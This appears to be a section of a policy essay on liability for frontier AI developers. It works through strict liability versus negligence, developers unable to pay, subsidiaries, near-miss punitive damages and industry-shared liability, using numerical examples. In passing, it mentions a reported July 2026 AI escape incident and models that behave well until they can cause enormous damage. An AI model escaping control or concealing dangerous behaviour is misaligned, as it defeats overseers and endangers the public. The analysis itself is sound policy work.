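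Suppose an AI agent run by a small logistics firm causes $100 million of harm. A court assigns 40% of the responsibility to the developer and 60% to the firm, which has only $10 million. The table shows what each side pays, in millions of dollars. Under several liability, the firm is assumed to divide its assets in proportion to what it owes.

| Rule | Firm indemnifies developer? | Victims receive | Developer pays | Firm pays |
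|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | No | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Several | Yes | 46 | 36 | 10 |
| Joint and several | No | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Joint and several | Yes | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Under several liability, the indemnity reduces the victims' recovery by $4 million, because the developer competes with them for the firm's assets. Under joint and several liability, the indemnity gives the developer nothing, because the firm's money has already run out. A firm with ample assets could pay the indemnity in full under either rule. Joint and several liability therefore gives a developer reason to check whether its customers can pay before relying on their indemnities.

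The liability rule can also change which customers the developer serves. Suppose the chance of this accident is 1%, and that before damages the sale would earn the developer $600,000 and the logistics firm $200,000. Expected harm is $1 million, more than their combined gain of $800,000, so the sale is not worth making. Under several liability, the two companies expect to pay only $500,000 between them, so they go ahead. Under joint and several liability, they expect to pay the full $1 million, so no access fee could make the sale profitable for both.

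Making the developer cover damages that its customers cannot pay also has drawbacks. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) finds that when customers differ in wealth, such a rule leads to too many safety features and makes some customers subsidise others. An AI developer that charged every business the same fee would pass the cost of its poorest customers' accidents on to customers that could pay for their own.

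Strict liability would give a developer more reason than negligence would to refuse small firms in risky lines of work or charge them more, even when they planned to use the model carefully. A developer that took due care would owe nothing under negligence, so it would not have to cover a careless customer's share of an award. Under strict liability, it could owe the whole award whenever its model contributed to the injury, even if the court assigned it only 5% of the responsibility.

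## What changes when the developer cannot pay in full

The developer in the previous sections could pay any award. If it can't, both rules may give it too little reason to take care, and strict liability loses most of its power to limit deployment. Economists have usually concluded that negligence works better in this situation, because a careful developer owes nothing. That conclusion depends on how courts treat causation and on how often victims can prove carelessness.

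### The judgment-proof problem

A developer is judgment-proof if an award would exceed its assets and insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the accident like one that would cost $30,000, because they would lose everything they own in either case.

Let *A* be the developer's assets, meaning everything its owners would lose if it went bankrupt, and assume for now that it has no insurance. If *A* is less than the harm, *h*, a strictly liable developer minimises

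*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*

instead of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Another dollar of precautions now saves the developer less than it saves the victims, so the developer stops spending too early. Shavell proves that its care falls as its assets fall, and that it takes no care at all if its assets are low enough.

Limited assets can have the same effect on a company's safety spending as a low chance of being sued. According to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, a company with $5 billion would spend as much on preventing the $200 billion accident in the running example as a company that could pay in full but that victims could hold liable only 2.5% of the time.

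The table shows the expected total cost, in millions of dollars, to a developer with $5 billion. Under negligence, the cost depends on which programme courts require as due care.

| Safety programme | Cost | Expected loss of assets | Total under strict liability | Total if courts require the comprehensive programme | Total if courts require the advanced programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
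| Basic | 10 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 5 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, which leaves $2 billion of expected harm. It makes the same choice under negligence if courts require the comprehensive programme. Even if courts never made mistakes, the developer would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme, because it would expect to lose only $100 million if it took no precautions at all.

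If courts require only the advanced programme, the developer complies, because complying costs $50 million and the basic programme would cost it $60 million in total. Expected harm falls to $1 billion. So negligence does better than strict liability here, but only because courts require less than the socially best level of care.

Under a lower standard, however, solvent developers would also stop at the advanced programme. Courts could in principle lower the standard only for poorer developers, but the standard of care is objective, and openly excusing a company because it was poor would reward companies for holding few assets.

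### How much a developer needs to own

Under strict liability, a developer needs assets of $37.5 billion before it chooses the comprehensive programme, even if it could not pay the whole $200 billion. A limit on what it can pay has the same effect here as incomplete damages, so the earlier threshold still applies.

Under negligence, it needs only $30 billion if courts require the comprehensive programme, because it owes nothing once it complies.

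In general, a developer under negligence meets the due-care standard, *d*, if *d* is no more than the lowest value of *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* it could achieve by spending less than *d*. Strict liability adds *p*(*d*)*A* to the cost of taking due care, because the developer still risks its assets in accidents that care does not prevent. J. S. Summers analysed this advantage of negligence in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), and Shavell extended the analysis to developers that dislike risk and can buy insurance.

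The next table gives the developer's choice at several levels of assets.

| Assets | Strict liability | Negligence, comprehensive programme required | Negligence, advanced programme required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | None | None | None |
| $5 billion | Basic | Basic | Advanced |
| $20 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $35 billion | Advanced | Comprehensive | Advanced |
| $50 billion | Comprehensive | Comprehensive | Advanced |

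If courts require the comprehensive programme, the choice between strict liability and negligence affects safety spending only when the developer has assets between $30 billion and $37.5 billion. Within that range, negligence prevents $800 million of expected harm. If courts require the advanced programme, negligence leads to more care than strict liability when assets are between $4 billion and $8 billion, and to less care when they are above $37.5 billion.

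These thresholds come from a choice among only four programmes. If a developer could adjust its spending a little at a time, under strict liability it would spend slightly too little as soon as its assets fell below $200 billion. Under negligence, it would keep meeting the full standard until its assets fell some way further, then cut its spending suddenly. Negligence could therefore have the advantage over a wider range of assets than the example suggests.

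### Why the advantage depends on a jump in liability

The $30 billion threshold assumes that a negligent developer pays for every accident. As an earlier section explained, negligence law in principle makes it pay only for harm that due care would have prevented. A developer with the advanced programme would then risk its assets in 0.4% of cases instead of 0.5%. It would prefer the comprehensive programme only if

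$200 million ≤ $50 million + 0.4% of *A*,

which again requires $37.5 billion.

This is not a coincidence of the numbers. With the causation requirement, a developer prefers due care to some lower spending, *x*, if

*d* ≤ *x* + [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*d*)]*A*.

Moving *p*(*d*)*A* to the left gives *d* + *p*(*d*)*A* ≤ *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*, which is the condition under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use this result to challenge the usual view that negligence is better for judgment-proof companies. For precautions that reduce the probability of an accident, the advantage of negligence comes entirely from the jump in liability when a developer falls below the standard.

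For the developer with $5 billion, the causation requirement also removes the benefit of a lower standard. If courts require the advanced programme, the basic programme costs $10 million plus a 0.5% chance of losing $5 billion. This expected cost of $35 million is less than the $50 million cost of complying, so the developer goes back to the basic programme.

If courts relied only on probabilities to decide causation, the jump would remain in some cases and liability would disappear in others. Suppose due care requires the comprehensive programme and a developer chooses the advanced one. Carelessness accounts for 80% of the remaining risk, so every victim can show that it probably caused their harm, and the threshold stays at $30 billion.

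But if due care requires only the advanced programme, a developer that chooses the basic one has exactly doubled the risk, and victims can win only if the risk more than doubled. The developer spends $10 million and never pays damages, however rich it is. Relaxing the burden of proof would restore the jump in liability for falling short of due care, and with it much of negligence's advantage. Earlier sections treated that jump mainly as a cause of overspending, but it can also correct underspending by a company that cannot pay in full.

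Negligence also loses some of its advantage over strict liability when carelessness is hard to prove. If plaintiffs can prove it only 60% of the time, the advanced programme becomes less risky for the developer, and the threshold for the comprehensive programme rises from $30 billion to $50 billion. Negligence does better than strict liability only if plaintiffs succeed more than 80% of the time. Difficulty in proving that the model was involved would raise the thresholds under both rules.

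Wrongly blaming careful developers has a smaller effect. If juries always identify a careless developer but also blame a careful one half the time, perhaps because the law makes developers prove that they took care, the threshold becomes about $33.3 billion. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that his behavioural malfunction doctrine would preserve some incentive for a company facing insolvency, since the company might still persuade the jury that it took care. Under strict liability, that would not be a defence.

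### How limited assets affect deployment

Limited assets also encourage a developer to deploy too often. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the company counts only the chance of losing its $100 million.

The five possible deployments from the earlier section have gains ranging from $100 million for the shopping agent to $900 million for the coding agent. This example assumes that each could cause the $200 billion catastrophe, and it ignores whatever the gains would add to the developer's assets. Under strict liability, a developer with $5 billion chooses the basic safety programme, so each deployment costs it at most $60 million in precautions and expected losses, and all five are profitable. Together they gain $2.35 billion, but they require $50 million of safety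 spending and cause $10 billion of expected harm, an expected net loss to society of $7.7 billion.

If courts applying negligence require the advanced programme, each deployment costs the developer $50 million, and the developer again makes all five. Society loses $2.9 billion, which is less than under strict liability only because each deployment is safer.

Under strict liability, the gain a solvent developer needs before deploying rises from $200 million to $400 million. For this developer, it rises only from $50 million to $60 million. Strict liability still discourages a few more deployments than negligence does, but it loses most of its advantage.

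Existing risks can also reduce how much a new one adds to a company's expected costs. A company can lose the same $5 billion only once, so after four deployments, the fifth adds about $58 million to its expected costs instead of $60 million. The difference is small here because accidents are unlikely. Another dangerous model would add much less to the expected costs of a company that already faced a high chance of bankruptcy.

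Safety regulation could require the comprehensive programme regardless of the developer's assets. But Shavell points out that regulation would not correct the excessive activity, because a company that complied would still not have to pay for the remaining harm. A $200 million safety requirement would stop deployment of the shopping agent but not of the biology assistant.

### Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar example

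Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers a better reason to avoid catastrophes that would bankrupt them. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. The safer release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The riskier release is considerably more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage.

Under strict liability, an accident would bankrupt the developer whichever release it chose, so it chooses the more profitable one. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, which would save the company. Ramakrishnan concludes that even a modestly better chance of escaping liability would be a significant incentive to choose the safer release.

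In this example, unlike in the four safety programmes, the developer can change the size of the harm but not the probability of an accident. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) shows that in such cases a strictly liable company either takes full care or spends nothing. Reducing the harm benefits the company only if the reduction would leave it solvent.

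Suppose the safer release would earn $2 billion less. Under strict liability, the developer would choose it only if it had at least $1.2 trillion in assets. Under negligence, if courts would treat the safer release as due care, the developer would need only $200 billion, because a 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $2 billion, equal to the lost profit. Ramakrishnan's claim is therefore correct for companies with assets between $200 billion and his $1 trillion limit.

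The causation requirement doesn't remove this advantage. A court might deduct the $1 trillion of harm that the safer release would also have caused, but the developer would still owe $4 trillion and lose all its assets.

Smaller companies would benefit too, if the precaution were cheap. Suppose the $5 billion developer could spend $20 million on a system that shuts down a compromised model and reduces the damage from $200 billion to $50 billion. Under strict liability, the system is worthless to the developer because either amount would bankrupt it. Under negligence, if due care consists of the basic programme and the shutdown system, the developer complies at a combined cost of $30 million. Since a 1% risk remains under the basic programme, the shutdown system reduces expected harm by $1.5 billion.

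But Ramakrishnan overstates how much a modest change in the odds of winning in court would matter. The developer can lose only its own assets, not trillions of dollars. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1% chance of bankruptcy is an expected loss of $5 billion, so improving its chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth $500 million. That would justify many precautions, but it would not justify giving up a release that would earn $2 billion more.

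The argument also depends on a court excusing the safer release, which still causes $10 billion of expected harm. Ramakrishnan argues elsewhere that releasing an unreasonably dangerous model can itself be negligent. If a court took that view here, the developer would lose the case after either release, and negligence would give it no more reason than strict liability to choose the safer one. The developer would have reason to withhold the model only if the release would earn less than 1% of its assets. The argument is strongest when the safer release benefits people enough to be reasonable despite its remaining risk.

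His four-programme example, in which the developer has $5 billion of assets, also supports negligence less than he suggests. He says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes, depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. The comprehensive programme costs more than the developer could ever save by adopting it. If courts always found the basic programme careless, the developer would choose the advanced one only if it expected to be cleared more than 60% of the time.

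Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, a developer's general counsel can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice would give the company some protection from bankruptcy. Strict liability removes that argument, so he expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to these risks.

This is plausible, though he cites no evidence that it happens. Under strict liability, lawyers could still argue for precautions that make an accident less likely, because these also make bankruptcy less likely. They would have a weaker case for precautions that only limit the damage.

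### When precaution looks cheap

An almost insolvent company can also spend too much on precautions, an effect T. R. Beard identified in 1990 in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*. In Shavell's model, spending on care does not reduce the assets available for damages. If precautions and damages are paid from the same funds, a company that goes bankrupt after spending on precautions has less left for its victims, who in effect pay part of the cost.

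A developer that would be bankrupt after an accident then minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)(*A* − *x*),

which is the same as [1 − *p*(*x*)]*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. It bears the cost of its precautions only if no accident happens.

A company may overspend on precautions if doing so leaves it unable to pay for an accident in full. Suppose a company has $110 million and could cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. It can spend $10 million on precautions and face a 50% chance of an accident, or spend $30 million and face a 32% chance. The expected cost to society, counting both precautions and harm, is $60 million with the cheaper precautions and $62 million with the more expensive ones. The company's own expected cost with the cheaper precautions is also $60 million, because it could still pay for all the harm. But after spending $30 million, it has only $80 million left to lose, which brings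 its expected cost down to $55.6 million. It therefore chooses the more expensive precautions, although the cheaper ones would be better for society.

In *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) write that a company that can't pay in full for the harm it causes may replace precautions that limit the damage with precautions that make an accident less likely. It gains nothing by limiting damage it can't pay for, but it still wants to avoid the accident. In an earlier version of the article, they show that such a company can take too much care only with precautions that make an accident less likely.

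The hidden subsidy equals the probability of the accident multiplied by the spending on care, so it is tiny for rare catastrophes. For the advanced programme, it is 0.5% of $50 million, or $250,000. Including it raises the threshold for the comprehensive programme under strict liability from $37.5 billion to about $37.51 billion.

The subsidy can also change which rule leads to more care. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability can do better than negligence when care costs money, because the two rules make a company pay damages with different probabilities. In the running example, if a negligent developer pays only for harm that due care would have prevented, its threshold becomes $37.55 billion. Strict liability does better only for a developer whose assets fall within a range about $40 million wide.

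The shift between types of precaution could matter more for AI. A developer facing bankruptcy might pay for tests before release but neglect the tools and staff needed to contain an attack under way. As in the shutdown example, strict liability can leave it with no reason to buy those tools even when they are cheap.

### Putting the risk in a subsidiary

A company can also choose how much it has to lose. Under limited liability, a corporation's shareholders, including any parent company, can usually lose only what they have invested in it. A parent can therefore move a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

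Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could release its model directly or through a subsidiary with $5 billion. Under strict liability, a direct release costs the developer $250 million for the comprehensive programme and the expected loss of assets. If it releases through the subsidiary and only the subsidiary's assets are at risk, it can use the basic programme, and the total cost falls to $60 million. The group saves $190 million, but expected harm rises from $200 million to $2 billion.

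Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme, a direct release costs the group $200 million, and releasing through the subsidiary saves it $140 million. The incentive to use a subsidiary is weaker than under strict liability but still strong. If courts require only the advanced programme, this subsidiary saves nothing, because the group would spend $50 million in either case. But if the subsidiary had less than $4 billion, carelessness would cost the group less than compliance.

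Courts can sometimes make a parent company pay what its subsidiary owes, which American lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually require some abuse, such as fraud or a failure to treat the subsidiary as a separate company. Giving the subsidiary too little money is rarely enough by itself. Shavell notes that holding a parent liable can reduce risk if the parent has assets of its own and can control what the subsidiary does.

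*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), an influential study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, compared the growth of small firms in more and less hazardous American industries. It estimated that the incentive to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

The study's result probably applies only partly to frontier AI. Many of the hazards it examined caused disease years after exposure, so a small firm could close before victims sued. Small firms also can't easily afford to train a frontier model. But an established developer could transfer a finished model to a thinly funded company, or leave risky uses to small business customers. The study suggests that stricter liability could encourage such arrangements, though its 20% estimate is weak evidence of how common they would be in AI.

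### Evidence from industrial pollution

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* provides more direct evidence on how subsidiaries behave. Under the US Superfund law, companies can be liable for cleaning up toxic sites even if they were not careless. Before *Bestfoods*, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled its subsidiary or had the power to do so. The Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent is liable only if it operated the polluting site itself or if a court can pierce the corporate veil.

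*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this change to study the effect of protecting parent companies. It compared plants in regions where the decision gave parents more protection with plants in regions where courts had already applied a narrow test. The data covered 1994 to 2003 and included 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main comparisons were between plants with the same parent and between plants that emitted the same chemicals.

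Toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies gained protection. These plants also took 15% to 17% fewer measures to reduce pollution from production, such as modifying equipment. The changes were concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof model predicts. Akey and Appel found no increase in emissions at plants without parent companies, which makes a regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution a less likely explanation.

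Investors seem to have expected parents to benefit. Around the Supreme Court hearing, share prices rose about one percentage point more for parents with many affected plants than for other parents. No similar difference appeared when the court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result.

The study is good evidence that companies take less care when they can leave losses in a subsidiary. The affected plants were in only a few court regions, but the result held when Akey and Appel excluded any one region. The study doesn't compare strict liability with negligence, so it can't show whether companies would have taken more care under negligence.

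The pollution study's figures also can't be used to estimate how much less an AI developer would spend on prevention. Factories pollute regularly, and regulators collect data on it every year. A developer deciding how to prevent a catastrophe has no comparable record, and its managers may misjudge a risk they have never seen materialise. Developers would probably still spend less, especially if a parent company closely controls a subsidiary's budget and safety decisions.

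The evidence that protection from liability increases risky activity is weaker. Akey and Appel found no clear increase in production or employment, though theory predicts one. They suggest that the costs of cleanup and pollution control are often fixed, so lowering them does not make each extra unit cheaper to produce. Much of the cost of making a frontier model safe is also fixed, so liability protection might have little effect on how many customers a developer serves after release. It could still affect whether the developer releases the model at all, which data on output at existing factories cannot show.

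## Harms larger than any developer's assets

The leading developers could pay for much larger accidents in late 2026 than a year earlier, but a catastrophe as costly as the Covid-19 pandemic would exceed their combined value. Once a harm exceeds a developer's assets, neither strict liability nor negligence gives the developer a further reason to prevent an even larger one. Three proposals try to restore that incentive. Courts could award extra damages after near misses, rivals could pay what one developer cannot, or the state could charge developers fees in advance.

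### What the leading developers could pay

A developer's incentive to take care depends on how much its owners could lose, which is roughly the company's market value. The amount victims can collect depends on the company's cash, what its assets would sell for, and whether investors would give it more money.

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30, 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). Its initial public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). That makes about $213 billion, ignoring anything the company has earned or spent since June. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

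OpenAI is still private, so it has no comparable public accounts. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its revenue as about $50 billion a year. A $20 billion award would have exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, but by late 2026 it was less than five months' revenue. OpenAI can also raise very large sums, including $122 billion in March 2026 alone.

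Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay large awards out of profit. Its third-quarter operating income was $40.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its earnings per share imply about 12.3 billion shares, which were worth about $3.6 trillion at the price given in 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results. Meta was worth a little more than Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, judging by a comparison in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

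*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two reference points for the size of a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate of the COVID-19 pandemic's cost to the United States is $16 trillion. The table compares harms of different sizes with each developer's resources.

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
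| $1 billion | Under 1% of its cash | A week's revenue | Two days' operating income |
| $20 billion | 9% of its cash | Five months' revenue | Six weeks' operating income |
| $200 billion | 94% of its cash | Four years' revenue | 15 months' operating income |
| $1 trillion | 67% of its value | 80% of its value | 28% of its value |
| $16 trillion | 11 times its value | 13 times its value | 4 times its value |

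In the running example, a developer under strict liability chooses the comprehensive safety programme only if it has at least $37.5 billion to lose, and cancels the biology assistant only if it has at least $100 billion to lose. All four companies are worth far more than either amount. For a $200 billion catastrophe, inability to pay is now mainly a problem with smaller developers, business customers and thinly funded subsidiaries. No company could pay for a $16 trillion catastrophe, because even the four companies together are worth only about $8 trillion.

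### Assets that shrink in a crisis

Victims could collect much less than these values suggest, partly because they would compete with other creditors. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at more than $665 billion and Alphabet's at $1.08 trillion.

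In an American bankruptcy, accident victims usually rank alongside ordinary suppliers. If Anthropic went bankrupt with $213 billion in cash and no other assets, owing victims $200 billion and suppliers the full $441 billion of contracts it cannot cancel, victims would receive about $66 billion, a third of what they were owed. In practice they would probably receive somewhat more, because suppliers could resell the contracted capacity and would then claim less.

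Share prices can also collapse just when a company needs to raise money. Even without an accident, Alphabet's shares fell 10% in a few hours after disappointing results in October, a loss of about $420 billion. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, then fell by about 17% that afternoon.

New investors would rescue a developer only if the surviving business were worth more than the developer owed. They could pay a $200 billion award in exchange for most of a company whose business was still worth $300 billion, but they would refuse if the accident had driven away so many customers that the business was worth only $150 billion.

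Rival developers' assets can also lose value at the same time. Alphabet owns stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, and its shareholdings produced a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter and a loss of $8.66 billion in the third. An accident that frightened investors away from AI would therefore reduce what Alphabet could pay in damages, even if another company caused the accident.

Losing customers after an accident would hurt a developer's owners under either liability rule. If an accident cut the developer's value from $1.5 trillion to $100 billion before any lawsuit, the owners could lose only the remaining $100 billion to damages. They would still have a strong reason to avoid the accident, but little of it would come from liability, so the choice between strict liability and negligence would matter less.

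### Expecting a rescue

A developer may also be less careful if it expects the government to rescue it. Trout calls this "charity hazard" and lists it among the distortions that can lead companies to take too little care.

A developer that expects a government rescue behaves as if it had fewer assets to lose. Under strict liability, a developer with $50 billion of assets would normally choose the comprehensive programme. But if its owners see a 30% chance that the government would pay the award and let them keep the company, an accident would cost them $35 billion on average. That is below the $37.5 billion threshold, so the developer chooses the advanced programme, and expected harm rises from $200 million to $1 billion. A rescue that compensated victims but left shareholders with nothing would not have this effect.

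The developers' commitments make a rescue more likely, because the failure of a company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars would damage many other firms. Friedman also suggests that rescuing a failing developer could make sense if it were close to a major safety breakthrough, or if foreign competitors might otherwise buy its assets.

But owners cannot count on political support for a rescue. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a national security risk, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Even so, a modest chance of a rescue weakens owners' incentive to invest in safety.

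### Why a larger harm adds no incentive

Suppose a strictly liable developer's owners have $1 trillion to lose, and a precaution would remove a 0.01% risk of an accident. If the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the precaution is worth $100 million to both society and the developer. If it would do $11 trillion of harm, the precaution is worth $1.1 billion to society but still only $100 million to the developer.

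Negligence has the same limit, because a developer that ignored the court's standard would also lose at most $1 trillion.

Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit and no court to hear it, so a developer's expected damages for causing it are zero. Social collapse could have the same result if courts stopped working or could not enforce their judgments. A developer's managers would have personal reasons to avoid either event, but those reasons would not make them take the full loss to everyone else into account.

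Private insurance would not cover all of the harm that exceeds a developer's assets. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks before a catastrophe happens. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to pay or would leave nobody able to collect. When a smaller accident shows that a developer had taken such a risk, the court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that could have happened. An incident like OpenAI's July 2026 escape might justify such damages if the same failure could have caused far greater harm.

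Suppose the developer with $1 trillion releases a model with a hidden flaw. The flaw has a 2% chance of causing an incident that does $50 million of harm and a 0.01% chance of causing the $11 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay only $1 trillion of the larger sum. The other $10 trillion is uncollectable, and its expected value is $1 billion. To make the developer bear that cost, punitive damages after the smaller incident would have to be

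$1 billion ÷ 2% = $50 billion.

In general, the award is *cU*/*q*, where *c* is the probability of the catastrophe, *U* is the uncollectable harm and *q* is the probability of the smaller incident.

Now suppose a $200 million safeguard would halve both probabilities. The table gives the developer's expected total cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Damages | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
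|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | 101 | 250.5 |
| Compensation and near-miss punitive damages | 1,101 | 750.5 |

The developer buys the safeguard only if it faces punitive damages as well as compensation. Buying it is the right choice because the safeguard prevents about $550 million of expected harm. Punitive damages also affect deployment, because the developer then releases the model only if it would gain more than $750.5 million, instead of $101 million.

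The effect of punitive damages on deployment depends on strict liability, because under negligence a careful developer would owe neither compensatory nor punitive damages. Weil would therefore combine strict liability with punitive damages and drop the usual requirement that the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly.

#### Constitutional limits

The award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court would be unlikely to allow it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few punitive awards would satisfy due process if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits. With a limit of nine to one, punitive damages could not exceed $450 million. Their expected value would be at most $9 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion that the developer ought to bear.

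The Supreme Court has sometimes considered harm that did not happen when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, and the leading opinion took account of how much the defendant's scheme could have cost its target. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts as potential harm. Almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside the case, so a jury could not use punitive damages to punish a developer for endangering them.

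Weil thinks courts have the power to make the changes he wants but expects legislatures to be more willing. A statute could settle the rule before the first accident, which courts cannot do, but it would still have to comply with the Constitution. A civil penalty paid to the state might be less open to constitutional challenge than punitive damages paid to a plaintiff, because the nine-to-one comparison would not apply in the same way, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

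#### Catastrophes without warning

Near-miss damages also depend on the smaller incident being likely enough. If the flaw had only a 0.05% chance of causing it, the award would have to be $2 trillion, twice the developer's assets. Since the uncollectable harm is ten times those assets, the smaller incident must be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe for the method to work fully.

Weil accepts this limitation. He says his proposal can deter large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones, and only if the company's managers expect those smaller incidents. Managers who believe a dangerous model would behave well until it could do enormous damage would expect no near misses, and so no punitive damages. He doubts that any politically realistic policy would do much about such risks.

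#### Suppressing incidents instead of risks

A developer might respond by preventing only the small incidents. Suppose a $20 million filter would stop every smaller incident without affecting the chance of a catastrophe. It would save the developer about $1 billion in expected damages but prevent only $1 million of expected harm. It would also remove the warning that might have led the developer to find the underlying flaw.

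Weil responds by making punitive damages depend on how closely the two risks are connected. A court would ask whether the cheapest ways of preventing the small incident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Here the cheapest precaution is the filter, which does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The court would therefore award no punitive damages, and the developer would have no reason to buy the filter.

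This removes the bad incentive, but the developer also no longer gains by buying the $200 million safeguard, so the catastrophic risk is left unpriced. The proposal works best when the same measures prevent both kinds of accident. Better control of what AI agents do on a company's computers might prevent both, but training a model to avoid embarrassing mistakes probably would not.

#### Estimating an unseen risk

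Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. A tenfold error in the 0.01% estimate would change the award from $50 billion to either $5 billion or $500 billion. Courts have no records of past AI catastrophes to check the estimate against, and each side could find experts to support its preferred figure.

The reply is that ordinary damages already rely on an estimate of zero for the probability of the uncollectable harm, and a cautious estimate could be more accurate. In the example, the developer would still buy the safeguard if courts underestimated the probability by two-thirds.

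Overestimates are more dangerous for deployment than for care. If the developer expected courts to award $500 billion, its expected costs would exceed $5 billion even with the safeguard, and it would withhold a model worth $2 billion after accounting for its real risks.

### Making the industry pay for what one developer cannot

Friedman proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay in full, the others should cover the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on American guaranty associations, in which other insurers contribute when one fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, and might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

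The scheme gives rivals a reason to care about one another's safety. Under strict liability, the developer with $5 billion of assets that faces the $200 billion catastrophe chooses the basic programme, which leaves a 1% risk. If it caused the catastrophe, its rivals would have to pay the remaining $195 billion, so their expected cost is $1.95 billion. The comprehensive programme would reduce that expected cost to $195 million.

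Moving to the comprehensive programme would cost the developer a net $145 million more, counting its lower risk of losing everything. Its rivals would save $1.755 billion, so they could pay it to change programmes and still be far better off. They might instead refuse to share technology with it, or agree on common standards and outside audits.

This is more likely in a small industry. With three equal rivals, each would save $585 million, so any one of them would gain by paying the whole $145 million. With 20 rivals, each would save only about $88 million and would have a reason to wait for the others to act.

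Friedman also expects the scheme to encourage developers to share safety methods, because a developer that made a rival safer would reduce what it might have to pay if that rival had an accident.

#### Careful firms and careless ones

One objection is that careful developers would pay for careless ones. If the formula assigned a careful developer 30% of the $195 billion shortfall, that developer would owe $58.5 billion for an accident it did nothing to cause. Friedman replies that safer companies would owe smaller shares, so each would still have an incentive to reduce its own risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank customers, similarly uses several measures of risk to decide how much each bank contributes.

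But computing power, model size and revenue measure how large a developer is, not how careful it is. A company that doubled its spending on safety tests would owe the same share, and could reduce it only by training smaller models or selling less. That might usefully limit activity, but a formula that rewarded care would need some way to observe it, and courts have the same difficulty under negligence.

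#### Moral hazard

Sharing the cost could also make a developer less careful, since others would pay for part of the harm. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has paid all it can. The developer then loses as much as it would without the scheme, so its incentive to be careful is no weaker.

Friedman considers lower triggers for cases where the developer's failure would itself be harmful, but these are riskier. If rivals took over every award above $20 billion, a strictly liable developer with $50 billion would choose the advanced programme instead of the comprehensive one. The scheme could require the developer to repay its rivals over time, which would restore the incentive as far as the developer could afford the repayments.

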